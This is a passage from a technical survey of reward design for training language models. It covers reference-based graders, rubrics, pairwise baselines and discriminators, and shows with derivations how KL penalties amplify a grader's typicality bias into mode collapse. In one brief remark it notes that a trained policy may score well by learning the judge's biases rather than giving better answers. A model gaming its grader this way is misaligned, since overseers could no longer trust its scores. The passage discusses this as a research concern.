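Averaging the token probabilities makes the score less sensitive to synonyms. For a three-token reference whose first token is a word the policy would rarely choose, changing the probabilities from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55, but raises the cube root of their product from 0.18 to 0.32. Longer references are more likely to contain such a token, and VeriFree, a similar method that multiplies the probabilities, excluded reference answers of more than seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems,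 fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

This score does not depend on the policy's own answer. If a question asks for any prime number above 100 and the reference is 101, reasoning that arrives at 103 makes the reference improbable and scores low. Reasoning that happens to use the reference's phrases scores higher, because a model assigns a phrase higher probability once it has appeared.

The average also gives no extra weight to decisive words. In the blood pressure example, reasoning that reached the wrong conclusion might cut the probabilities of "lowers" and "relaxing" from 0.9 to 0.05, but this would reduce the score by only 0.17. The sound reasoning would still score higher, which is an improvement on F1.

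Subtracting r′ has less effect than it seems to, because r′ is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels out under GRPO unless a score reaches the limit of 0 or 1. Removing the subtraction still lowered the score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a maths benchmark. The benefit presumably comes from those limits, or from a separate step that drops prompts whose rewards vary too little.

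Yu and colleagues checked the score against human marks on 100 prompts, each with both correct and incorrect responses. They measured how often a grader scored a correct response above an incorrect one. On general questions, a rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and a trained verifier model 69%. The probability score did better than both, even with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.1% on four general benchmarks when trained with the probability score, compared with 54.7% with the rule-based checker and 54.8% with the verifier model. All three graders use reference answers, so the experiment compares ways of using a reference but doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

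### An AI judge with the reference in its prompt

An AI judge can recognise a paraphrase, which removes the worst fault of word overlap. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in which GPT-4o mini rated the policy's response from 1 to 10, given the prompt and a reference answer. A second judge did the same without the reference.

A request to compare an answer with a reference does not specify which features should match. The judge may mark a response down for omitting a minor caveat in the reference or for taking another valid approach. Any error in the reference counts against responses that avoid it. The references in this study came from experts or from stronger language models. When a stronger model wrote the reference, a judge that rewards resemblance may also reward that model's style. The judge's own preferences, including self-preference,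 can still affect the rating.

### Rubrics written from a reference

A rubric breaks the comparison into separate questions. For each prompt, Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model the reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "essential" or "optional". In one version, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

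r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights wⱼ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In a second version, which gave the best results overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

The wording of a response matters less under a rubric, but the reference's particular choices can become requirements. One published example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full deficit of 780 mEq and recommends a cautious partial dose of about 150 mEq. The rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion, and another criterion is that the response calculates the 780 mEq deficit. With the weights above, a response that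 recommended a different partial dose and met every other criterion would score 0.81, even if a clinician thought its dose equally safe.

How much a rubric helps depends on the reference. In a chemistry example, the reference is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, most of which concern explanations that the reference doesn't contain. The model that wrote the rubric must have added those criteria, so they reflect its idea of a good answer.

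Training policies on full rubrics instead of essential criteria alone raised their score on a set of medical conversations from 34.9% to 37.2%. But each extra criterion also reduces the range of answers that can earn full marks. Generic rubrics, which use one fixed list for every prompt, avoid that problem but did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

Some methods also generate the reference, as in *Compute as Teacher* (2025), where a model synthesises a pseudo-reference. When a program can check answers, the reward is 1 if a response's final answer matches the pseudo-reference and 0 otherwise. For open-ended tasks, the model uses the pseudo-reference to write yes-or-no criteria. The paper argues that such criteria reward content over style, but they can still turn the model's usual advice into a requirement. For example, one pseudo-reference on a health question recommends dietary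 changes, exercise and medical follow-up.

Rubrics can also supplement answer checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results by combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions than by using either alone. Another group used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in maths solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer.

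### Winning or losing against a baseline response

A baseline response sets the quality that the policy's response has to match or beat. Suppose the baseline has quality 7, and a response earns 1 if it is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. Responses of quality 6, 7, 8 and 9 then earn 0, 1, 1 and 1. In a GRPO group of those four, the first gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. The policy learns to avoid the response of quality 6, but the reward doesn't favour 9 over 7. Once all the policy's responses reach 7, they all earn 1 and the reward no longer provides a training signal.

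*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a smoother reward, the probability that the response beats a stored "ground-truth anchor". The table below applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the same four responses, treating quality as the reward. The last row uses a moving baseline. Each response is compared with those of a policy that gives all four equally often, and a tie counts as half a win.

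| Quality of the response | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a baseline of 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win probability against a baseline of 7 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Win rate against the policy's own responses | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The smooth reward still favours 9 over 8, but each further improvement adds less reward. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* presents this saturation as an advantage, because the policy has less reason to over-optimise on prompts where it already beats the anchor. The drawback is that the policy also has less incentive to become much better than the anchor.

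Competing against the current policy restores the incentive. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that if all of a policy's responses are worse than the best available and a small amount of probability moves to a better one, training makes that better response more likely. A second-best response that holds most of the probability can still temporarily gain probability relative to the best one, which happened in 3.2% of 200,000 random simulated cases.

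Win rates also ignore how much better the winning response is. For example, a response type that has quality 8 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise will beat one that always has quality 7.5 in 90% of comparisons, although its average quality is only 7.2. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that training on comparisons can favour responses with lower average quality for this reason.

A judge's other biases matter more when the response and the baseline are close in quality. Suppose a judge gives familiar phrasing a bonus equal to 0.4 units of quality. In a tie, the bonus raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the response is already three units better than the baseline, the bonus adds only about 1.5 percentage points. A moving baseline keeps many comparisons close, so a small preference for familiar text keeps affecting the results. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare pairs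 of responses using explicit principles, which might weaken this preference by directing the judge to particular qualities.

Reference responses can also provide a baseline to subtract from a reward model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this for choosing training data. They had six reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30%, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0–4 scale because it moved selections away from prompts with better responses. The same subtraction would cancel out under GRPO.

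### Discriminators trained on a target model's text

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell two sources of text apart. When used as a grader, it gives higher scores to responses that look as if they came from a chosen target model.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate response. In pretraining, POLAR learns to score a pair of responses higher if both come from the same language model than if they come from different ones. Anything that identifies a model can help with this task, including its formatting and usual openings, so pretraining rewards resemblance in style as well as substance.

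A second training stage uses human rankings of three responses from one model. The best serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because the same model wrote all three, POLAR can't tell them apart by author, so its score should depend more on qualities that people care about.

Chi and colleagues train a discriminator on pairs of responses to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's. The discriminator scores each response without a reference answer to compare it with. The student trains on these scores with GRPO, and the discriminator keeps learning from the student's latest responses.

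Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the score that an ideal discriminator of this kind would give. Let τ be the target model's distribution and q the student's. Given responses a and b, one from each model, the odds that a is the target's are τ(a)q(b) to τ(b)q(a). The Bradley-Terry model sets the difference between two scores equal to the log of those odds, so the score must be

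r(x, y) = log [τ(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. The score therefore depends on how much more often the target gives a response than the student does.

In their example, the target gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The discriminator then scores A 2.77 higher than B. If the student reached 80% and 20%, the two answers would score the same. If it overshot to 95% and 5%, B would score 1.56 higher, which would push the student back towards the target. An ideal discriminator that is updated as the student changes therefore favours the target's proportions, including how varied its answers are. If the target told the same coffee joke 95% of the time, the student would learn to do so too.

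A frozen discriminator lacks this correction, so A keeps its advantage of 2.77 however often the student gives it. When Chi and colleagues trained a student against a frozen discriminator, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, far from the target's style. With a discriminator that kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

A constantly updated discriminator may lose the ability to detect faults that the student has only recently stopped showing. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. In the example, if recent versions of the student gave A and B equally often, this mixture cuts the gap from 2.77 to 2.01. Across two student models, using the mixture improved judged quality by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on current responses alone.

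### What a reference adds to quality

A judge with a correct answer in its prompt can check claims that it might otherwise accept because they read well. The reference should also make the judge less likely to favour an answer for being longer or more heavily formatted. Two studies trained policies with and without references.

| Study | Grader | Measure | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
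| Gunjal and colleagues | Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | HealthBench, 1,000 prompts | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Rubrics | HealthBench, 1,000 prompts | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Dou and colleagues | Reward model, 1.8B parameters | Average of 20 benchmarks | 57.60 | 59.45 |
| Dou and colleagues | Reward model, 7B parameters | Average of 20 benchmarks | 59.73 | 60.76 |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with marking criteria from physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on another 1,000. Giving a plain judge the reference answer raised the trained model's score by 7.8 points, the largest effect in their table. Rubrics written without a reference did about as well, so explicit criteria can provide much of the same benefit. A better rubric writer also helps. Without references, rubrics from o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%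 and those from GPT-4o to 34.2%. With references, rubrics from o3-mini led to 35.9%.

Training and the main evaluation both used GPT-4o mini as the judge. A policy might therefore score well because it had learned that judge's biases rather than how to give better answers, though this would apply with or without references.

Dou and colleagues ran their comparison on reward models without POLAR's special pretraining, using InternLM3-8B-Instruct as the policy. With the 7B reward model, the reference raised coding scores by 2.3 points and knowledge scores by 2.0, but barely changed scores for instruction-following and general tasks. We would expect this if references mainly supply facts. But with the 1.8B reward model, instruction-following gained most, at 4.4 points, so a reference may also help a weak grader identify the prompt's requirements.

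Better grades for imitation can't be the whole explanation. Both studies also fine-tuned policies directly on reference answers, and these did worse than policies trained with a reference-based grader. The fine-tuned policy in Gunjal and colleagues' study scored 20.4%. In Dou and colleagues' study, fine-tuning left InternLM3 almost unchanged at 56.44, while training with POLAR's 7B version raised it to 63.18.

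Results from trained policies deserve more weight here than a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, neither of which used references in training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger learned judge. Yu and colleagues' 100 marked prompts are therefore weaker evidence for their reward than the benchmark results.

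### What happens to spread

None of the comparisons in the table measured how much a policy's answers to the same prompt vary. Gunjal and colleagues generated their HealthBench answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one response per prompt. Dou and colleagues reported benchmark scores, which do not measure how many different good answers a policy can give.

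Yu and colleagues tracked token entropy, the policy's uncertainty about each next token, and saw no collapse during training. They attribute this to a change in GRPO's update limits that lets improbable tokens gain probability more easily. Token entropy is also an indirect measure of spread, because a policy can vary the wording of its reasoning widely and still reach the same answer every time.

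The most direct evidence comes from a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, which trained a student model, a single bell curve, to match a distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 with several peaks. Fine-tuning on the target's samples spread the student's probability across all the numbers, whereas training against a discriminator concentrated it on peaks it could reach. The ideal score favours the target's full proportions, but a single bell curve cannot form several separate peaks, so the student had to either cover all the numbers loosely or concentrate on one region. A language model's output distribution is far less restricted. The experiment changed both the training method and the source of the signal, and it had no reference-free grader for comparison.

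Comparing the policies trained on ratings from Gunjal and colleagues' two judges would be a much better test, because the policies differ only in whether the judge had a reference. Researchers could draw fifty responses per prompt from each policy and count the distinct answers that a clinician would accept. This would show whether the 7.8-point gain came with less variety.

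## How training amplifies a small preference for typical text

A grader's preference for typical text may be weak. In the HelpSteer data, an advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. A policy trained on such a grader can end up with a much stronger preference, because training increases the policy's reward rather than matching the grader's preferences in proportion. The size of this effect depends largely on the KL penalty.

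### Reward without a penalty

If 51% of labellers prefer joke A to joke B, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A higher by log(51/49), or 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always tells joke A, even though 49% of labellers prefer B. Moving from an even split to A alone raises expected reward by only 0.02, but nothing in the objective offsets that gain.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that a better reward would not stop a model from converging on a single response. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, we would not want a language model to produce only that response. The paper attributes the problem to an objective that treats the model only as a policy, when it is also a generative model that should represent a distribution of texts.

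### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty included, and leaving out the prompt x for brevity, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it gives

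J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the best possible policy is π*, which makes the KL divergence zero. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference". It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward.

Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If the reference policy tells jokes A and B equally often, the reward gap of 0.04 has the following effect.

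| β | Share of joke A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.04 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% |

The lower values of β are realistic. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as commonly used, and points out that a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04, the original setting in the TRL training library, as strong regularisation. In its maths experiments with GRPO, this value delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, probably because it held the policy too close to the base model. Other developers have dropped the penalty altogether. *SAGE* (2026) lists several such projects and argues that relaxing the penalty is not a principled solution.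 Without the penalty, the formula for π* does not apply, and the relevant limit is the 100 to 0 result.

Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group with four copies of A and four of B, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.04 or by 4. The closed form is therefore only a rough guide to how much GRPO amplifies a small preference, and may well understate it.

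### The sharpening exponent

Zhang and colleagues put their typicality term into this formula. Their reward is r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y), plus noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. The factor exp(r/β) then contains exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

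When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of π_ref. Suppose three coffee jokes are tied and the reference policy produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, γ is 1.5. Raising the three probabilities to this power gives 0.465, 0.164 and 0.032, and dividing each result by their sum gives the new shares.

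| α | β | γ | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.00002 |

Without typicality bias, the tied jokes keep their proportions at every β. With the bias, weakening the penalty by lowering β turns the model's moderate preference for the more typical jokes into a near-total one, even though the grader hasn't changed.

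*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with KL regularisation, every response with a nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. The paper says this "prevents mode collapse", which seems to contradict the amplification described above, but the remaining probability can be very small. A user would have to ask about 47,000 times to expect to hear the third joke once.

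The bias can also lower quality. When β is very small, the policy settles on the response with the highest total reward. With α = 0.5, joke 1 gets a bonus of 0.5 × log 6, or about 0.9, over joke 3. Joke 3 would therefore lose even if it were slightly better. To tie, it would have to be good enough to win 71% of comparisons with joke 1 among unbiased raters.

The exponent applies to the probability of each exact text, which puts ideas with many possible wordings at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good jokes might each have a 50% chance under the reference policy, but one always appears in the same words while the other has ten wordings at 5% each. With γ = 1.5, the joke with fixed wording rises to 76%.

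The simple form of γ also assumes that the same model defines typicality and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. If the penalty uses a fine-tuned model but what raters find familiar is closer to the base model, the formula multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. Training then pulls the policy towards text typical of the base model, which may differ from the fine-tuned model's default output.

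### Why the HelpSteer weight does not give the exponent

The weight of 0.57 from HelpSteer applies to the average per token, so the equivalent α for a whole response of 200 tokens is about 0.003. With β set to 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.03. Using 0.57 as the weight for the whole response would incorrectly give 6.7.

Even an exponent of 1.03 can have a large effect on long responses, because their total probabilities differ enormously. One standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs is about 0.6 in log-probability per token, or 120 over 200 tokens. Multiplying that by 0.003 gives a reward gap of about 0.34. This gap multiplies the odds of the more typical response over its rival by 1.4 at β = 1 and by about 30 at β = 0.1. For long text, the reward gap divided by β is a better measure of the size of the effect than the exponent.

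Even these figures are only illustrative, because the units differ too. The regression estimated the odds that one response had a higher helpfulness rating than another, whereas a reward model's scale depends on its training data and any normalisation that developers apply. If they divide all rewards by ten and leave β unchanged, the effect of the bias on log-odds shrinks tenfold. Some of the 0.57 probably also reflects real quality that correctness ratings miss. To find the exponent for a particular training run, researchers would have to measure typicality bias in that run's reward model after normalisation and combine it with the run's β.

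### A biased reference policy and an unbiased reward

Xiao and colleagues start from the same closed form but assume a perfect reward model. Take the prompt "Please suggest a drink", and suppose that 51% of raters prefer the answer "coffee" and 49% prefer "tea". If the reference policy says "coffee" 90% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy's share is

0.9 × 0.51 / (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.49) = 0.904

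The raters are almost evenly split, but the policy recommends coffee 90% of the time. If the reference policy had favoured tea by 90 to 10, the same raters and reward would have produced a policy that recommends coffee only 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the reference policy gives one of the two responses almost no probability and the trained policy almost never produces it, however many people prefer it.

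They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy's relative probability for the pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a response's probability tends to shrink exponentially with its length. This effect of length also weakens the link between their measurement and minority opinions. A long answer in favour of tea may have a far lower probability than a short one in favour of coffee, even if the policy recommends the two drinks equally often, because there are so many ways to write the long answer.

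Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the objective's optimum is distorted too. Xiao and colleagues also show that the distortion persists when the KL divergence is replaced with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences.

### Matching preferences with an entropy term

Their remedy removes the reference policy from the objective. They define a preference-matching policy as one that gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so that a 51 to 49 preference between two responses produces them in a ratio of 51 to 49. They then ask which penalty has this policy as its optimum, and prove that, apart from terms with no effect on the solution, only one does:

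maximise E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

The average of −log π(y|x) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. The result follows from the earlier derivation with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the preference of 51 to 49 would again become 60 to 40. GX-Chen and colleagues note that entropy terms turn small reward gaps into exponential differences, just as KL penalties do.

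The method failed on real text. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unreadable output with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48. The likely reason for the failure is the number of possible responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, and almost all are nonsense. An entropy term gives every sequence some probability according to its reward. Even if a sensible response is a million times as likely as any one nonsensical sequence, the nonsensical sequences are far more likely in total. The KL penalty avoids this because the reference policy already gives most of them very low probability.

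Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version that uses the entropy term for responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a cutoff, and the ordinary KL term for the rest. Among responses above the cutoff, the optimum still matches the reward model's preferences. They tested cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any long response has a total probability that high, so the code presumably applies the cutoff to each token. If it does, this match is no longer strictly guaranteed for whole responses.

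To measure success, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for the two responses and the reward model's, where lower is better. The table compares standard training with the conditional version, using the cutoff with the lowest divergence in each setting.

| Model | β | Cutoff | Divergence | Mean length | Perplexity | Entropy |
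|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 4.82 → 5.64 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 5.48 → 6.17 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 6.64 → 6.78 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 6.81 → 7.08 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT come from different values of β, each the one with the largest gain for that model. Responses became about twice as long, and some settings averaged 256 or 257 tokens, which suggests that many responses hit a length limit. Entropy fell even though the method adds an entropy term. The entropy figures are small enough that they are probably per-token averages, so a longer response could still have more total entropy, but they are not evidence that users would see more varied answers. The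 models are also small and date from 2022 and 2023, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

### An objective with a narrow optimum

In the ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that, under common settings, the objective's target distribution concentrates on a single high-reward region. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would then produce a narrow policy.

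The argument rests on the formula for the ratio of two responses' probabilities. If rewards differ even slightly and β is small, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. If rewards are equal, as when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, the responses keep their reference proportions whatever β is, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. "Collapse" is a strong word for the equal-reward case, because the optimal policy is as varied among correct answers as the reference policy was.

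Between these cases, a response with a higher reward can compensate for a lower reference probability. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, the two good regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts a switch from the more typical region to the higher-reward one at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. But each pair of responses has its own balancing point, so no single β can keep all good responses likely.

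Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), builds this condition into the reward. It takes the good responses in a batch, meaning those with a reward of at least τ, and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z. Every good response then gets the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

With β = 0.1, the three tied jokes would get bonuses of 0, 0.07 and 0.18, and each would have a one-third share at the optimum. In terms of the earlier formula, MARA adds a typicality term with α = −β, which lowers the exponent γ to 0.

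GX-Chen and colleagues first tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Under ordinary training, across a range of β values, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs chose 1, which the base model also favoured, but the paper's wording implies that some chose 2. A policy at the theoretical optimum would have kept the base model's proportions, so the closed form cannot explain at least the runs that chose 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies in many areas of reinforcement learning collapse onto a few outcomes even when others earn the same reward.

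The benefits were less clear on open-ended chat. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a Skywork reward model and scored its answers with a different one. They ran MARA with the usual KL penalty and with a forward KL penalty, which swaps the two distributions.

| Training | Score from other reward model | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
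| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's answers scored higher and varied more in wording, but their semantic diversity stayed below the starting model's. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Ordinary training had barely reduced that number, so there was little collapse to repair. In a drug-discovery test, using MARA with a molecule-generating model yielded slightly more high-scoring molecules on average, but measures of their overall structural variety changed little or, in one case, got worse.

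### Biased data or a biased objective

Each term in the exponent γ = 1 + α/β corresponds to one of the two diagnoses. The 1 is the reference policy's influence, which Xiao and colleagues object to, and α/β is the grader's typicality bias, magnified by a weak penalty. We can use the same three tied jokes to compare what each objective would do with an unbiased grader and a biased one.

| Objective | Exponent on π_ref | Shares with α = 0 | Shares with α = 0.5 |
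|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1 + α | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1 + 10α | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.985, 0.015, 0.00002 |
| Preference matching | α | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |
| MARA | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

For tied answers, the data-bias account better explains why trained models are narrower than their base models. A KL penalty with an unbiased grader leaves the proportions of tied answers unchanged, so it can explain why training fails to correct a skew but not why the skew gets worse. The objective still matters a great deal, because the same α has a mild effect at β = 1 and an overwhelming one at β = 0.1. Preference matching would remove most of the damage without changing the data, although it would still reproduce the raters' own typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026)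 makes a similar point about perfectly estimated rewards. MARA overrides the grader's ranking among good responses, so it discards real differences in quality along with the bias. It also uses the biased score to decide which responses are good, so it doesn't help an unusual joke that falls just below the threshold.

A small β magnifies the random errors that real reward models make on individual responses, as well as typicality bias. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.1 is enough to determine which response becomes the default. Typicality bias should push the policy towards the base model's most probable answer, whereas random error should often push it towards some other answer, and a different one after the reward model is retrained. Researchers could test this by training several policies against reward models fitted with different random seeds and comparing the policies' defaults with the base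 model's.

A third explanation is the direction of the KL divergence used to fit the policy to its target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the usual direction leads a model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a solution. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that this neglect occurs when a model is too simple to represent the target, and that a flexible model can match the target with either direction. They show that when outputs have equal rewards, a forward KL penalty also keeps them in the reference model's proportions.

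The disagreement depends on whether a language model can reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses what happens if it can't. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over ten options. Training can reach either a policy that keeps all ten but makes errors 2% of the time, or one that always gives the same correct answer. The second policy earns 0.02 more reward, but its KL penalty is about 2.4β larger, so it becomes the better choice once β is below about 0.008. In this case a weak penalty causes collapse even though there is no typicality bias and all ten answers earn the same reward. The paper presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and how often this situation arises with large models is unknown.

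These mechanisms do not make narrowing inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Whether raters' proportions are the right target

Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong solution to a maths problem, a model shouldn't give that solution 10% of the time. The case for matching is strongest when users want the proportions themselves, as in a simulated survey.

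For most creative and practical requests, a split between raters probably reflects a difference in quality. When 70% of people prefer one explanation to another, the preferred one is most likely clearer, and a policy that gave the worse one 30% of the time would serve users poorly. The problem grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose one response beats each of a hundred others in 90% of comparisons. Preference matching gives it a weight of 9 against 1 for each rival, so the policy would produce the best response only 9 times in 109, or about 8% of the time.

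How raters' preferences are split also depends on who the raters are. Xiao and colleagues concede that a labelling team may not represent wider human preferences, and their method would pass that team's preferences on to the model. MARA avoids this by giving acceptable answers equal shares, which suits a request to name a US state. But if a population is split 90 to 10 between two acceptable opinions, the model would give them 50 to 50. A training run normally applies one objective to every kind of prompt, so developers who want the right spread for each kind would have to sort the prompts first.

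## Graders that pass any adequate answer, and why training still narrows

Some graders, such as maths checkers and pass-or-fail comparisons with a baseline, give every acceptable answer the same reward. If training with a KL penalty reached its exact optimum, these answers would keep their original odds relative to one another. But nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs with two equally rewarded numbers collapsed to one of them. The cause is probably the steps that training takes on the way to the optimum.

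### What the reward leaves open

Without a KL penalty, the expected reward from a pass-or-fail grader is the total probability of the correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy that always gives the same correct solution earns the maximum reward, as does one that chooses evenly among a hundred correct ones. Because the reward is the same, the course of training determines which policy emerges. Lochab and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0 throughout, which removes any pull towards the reference policy's proportions.

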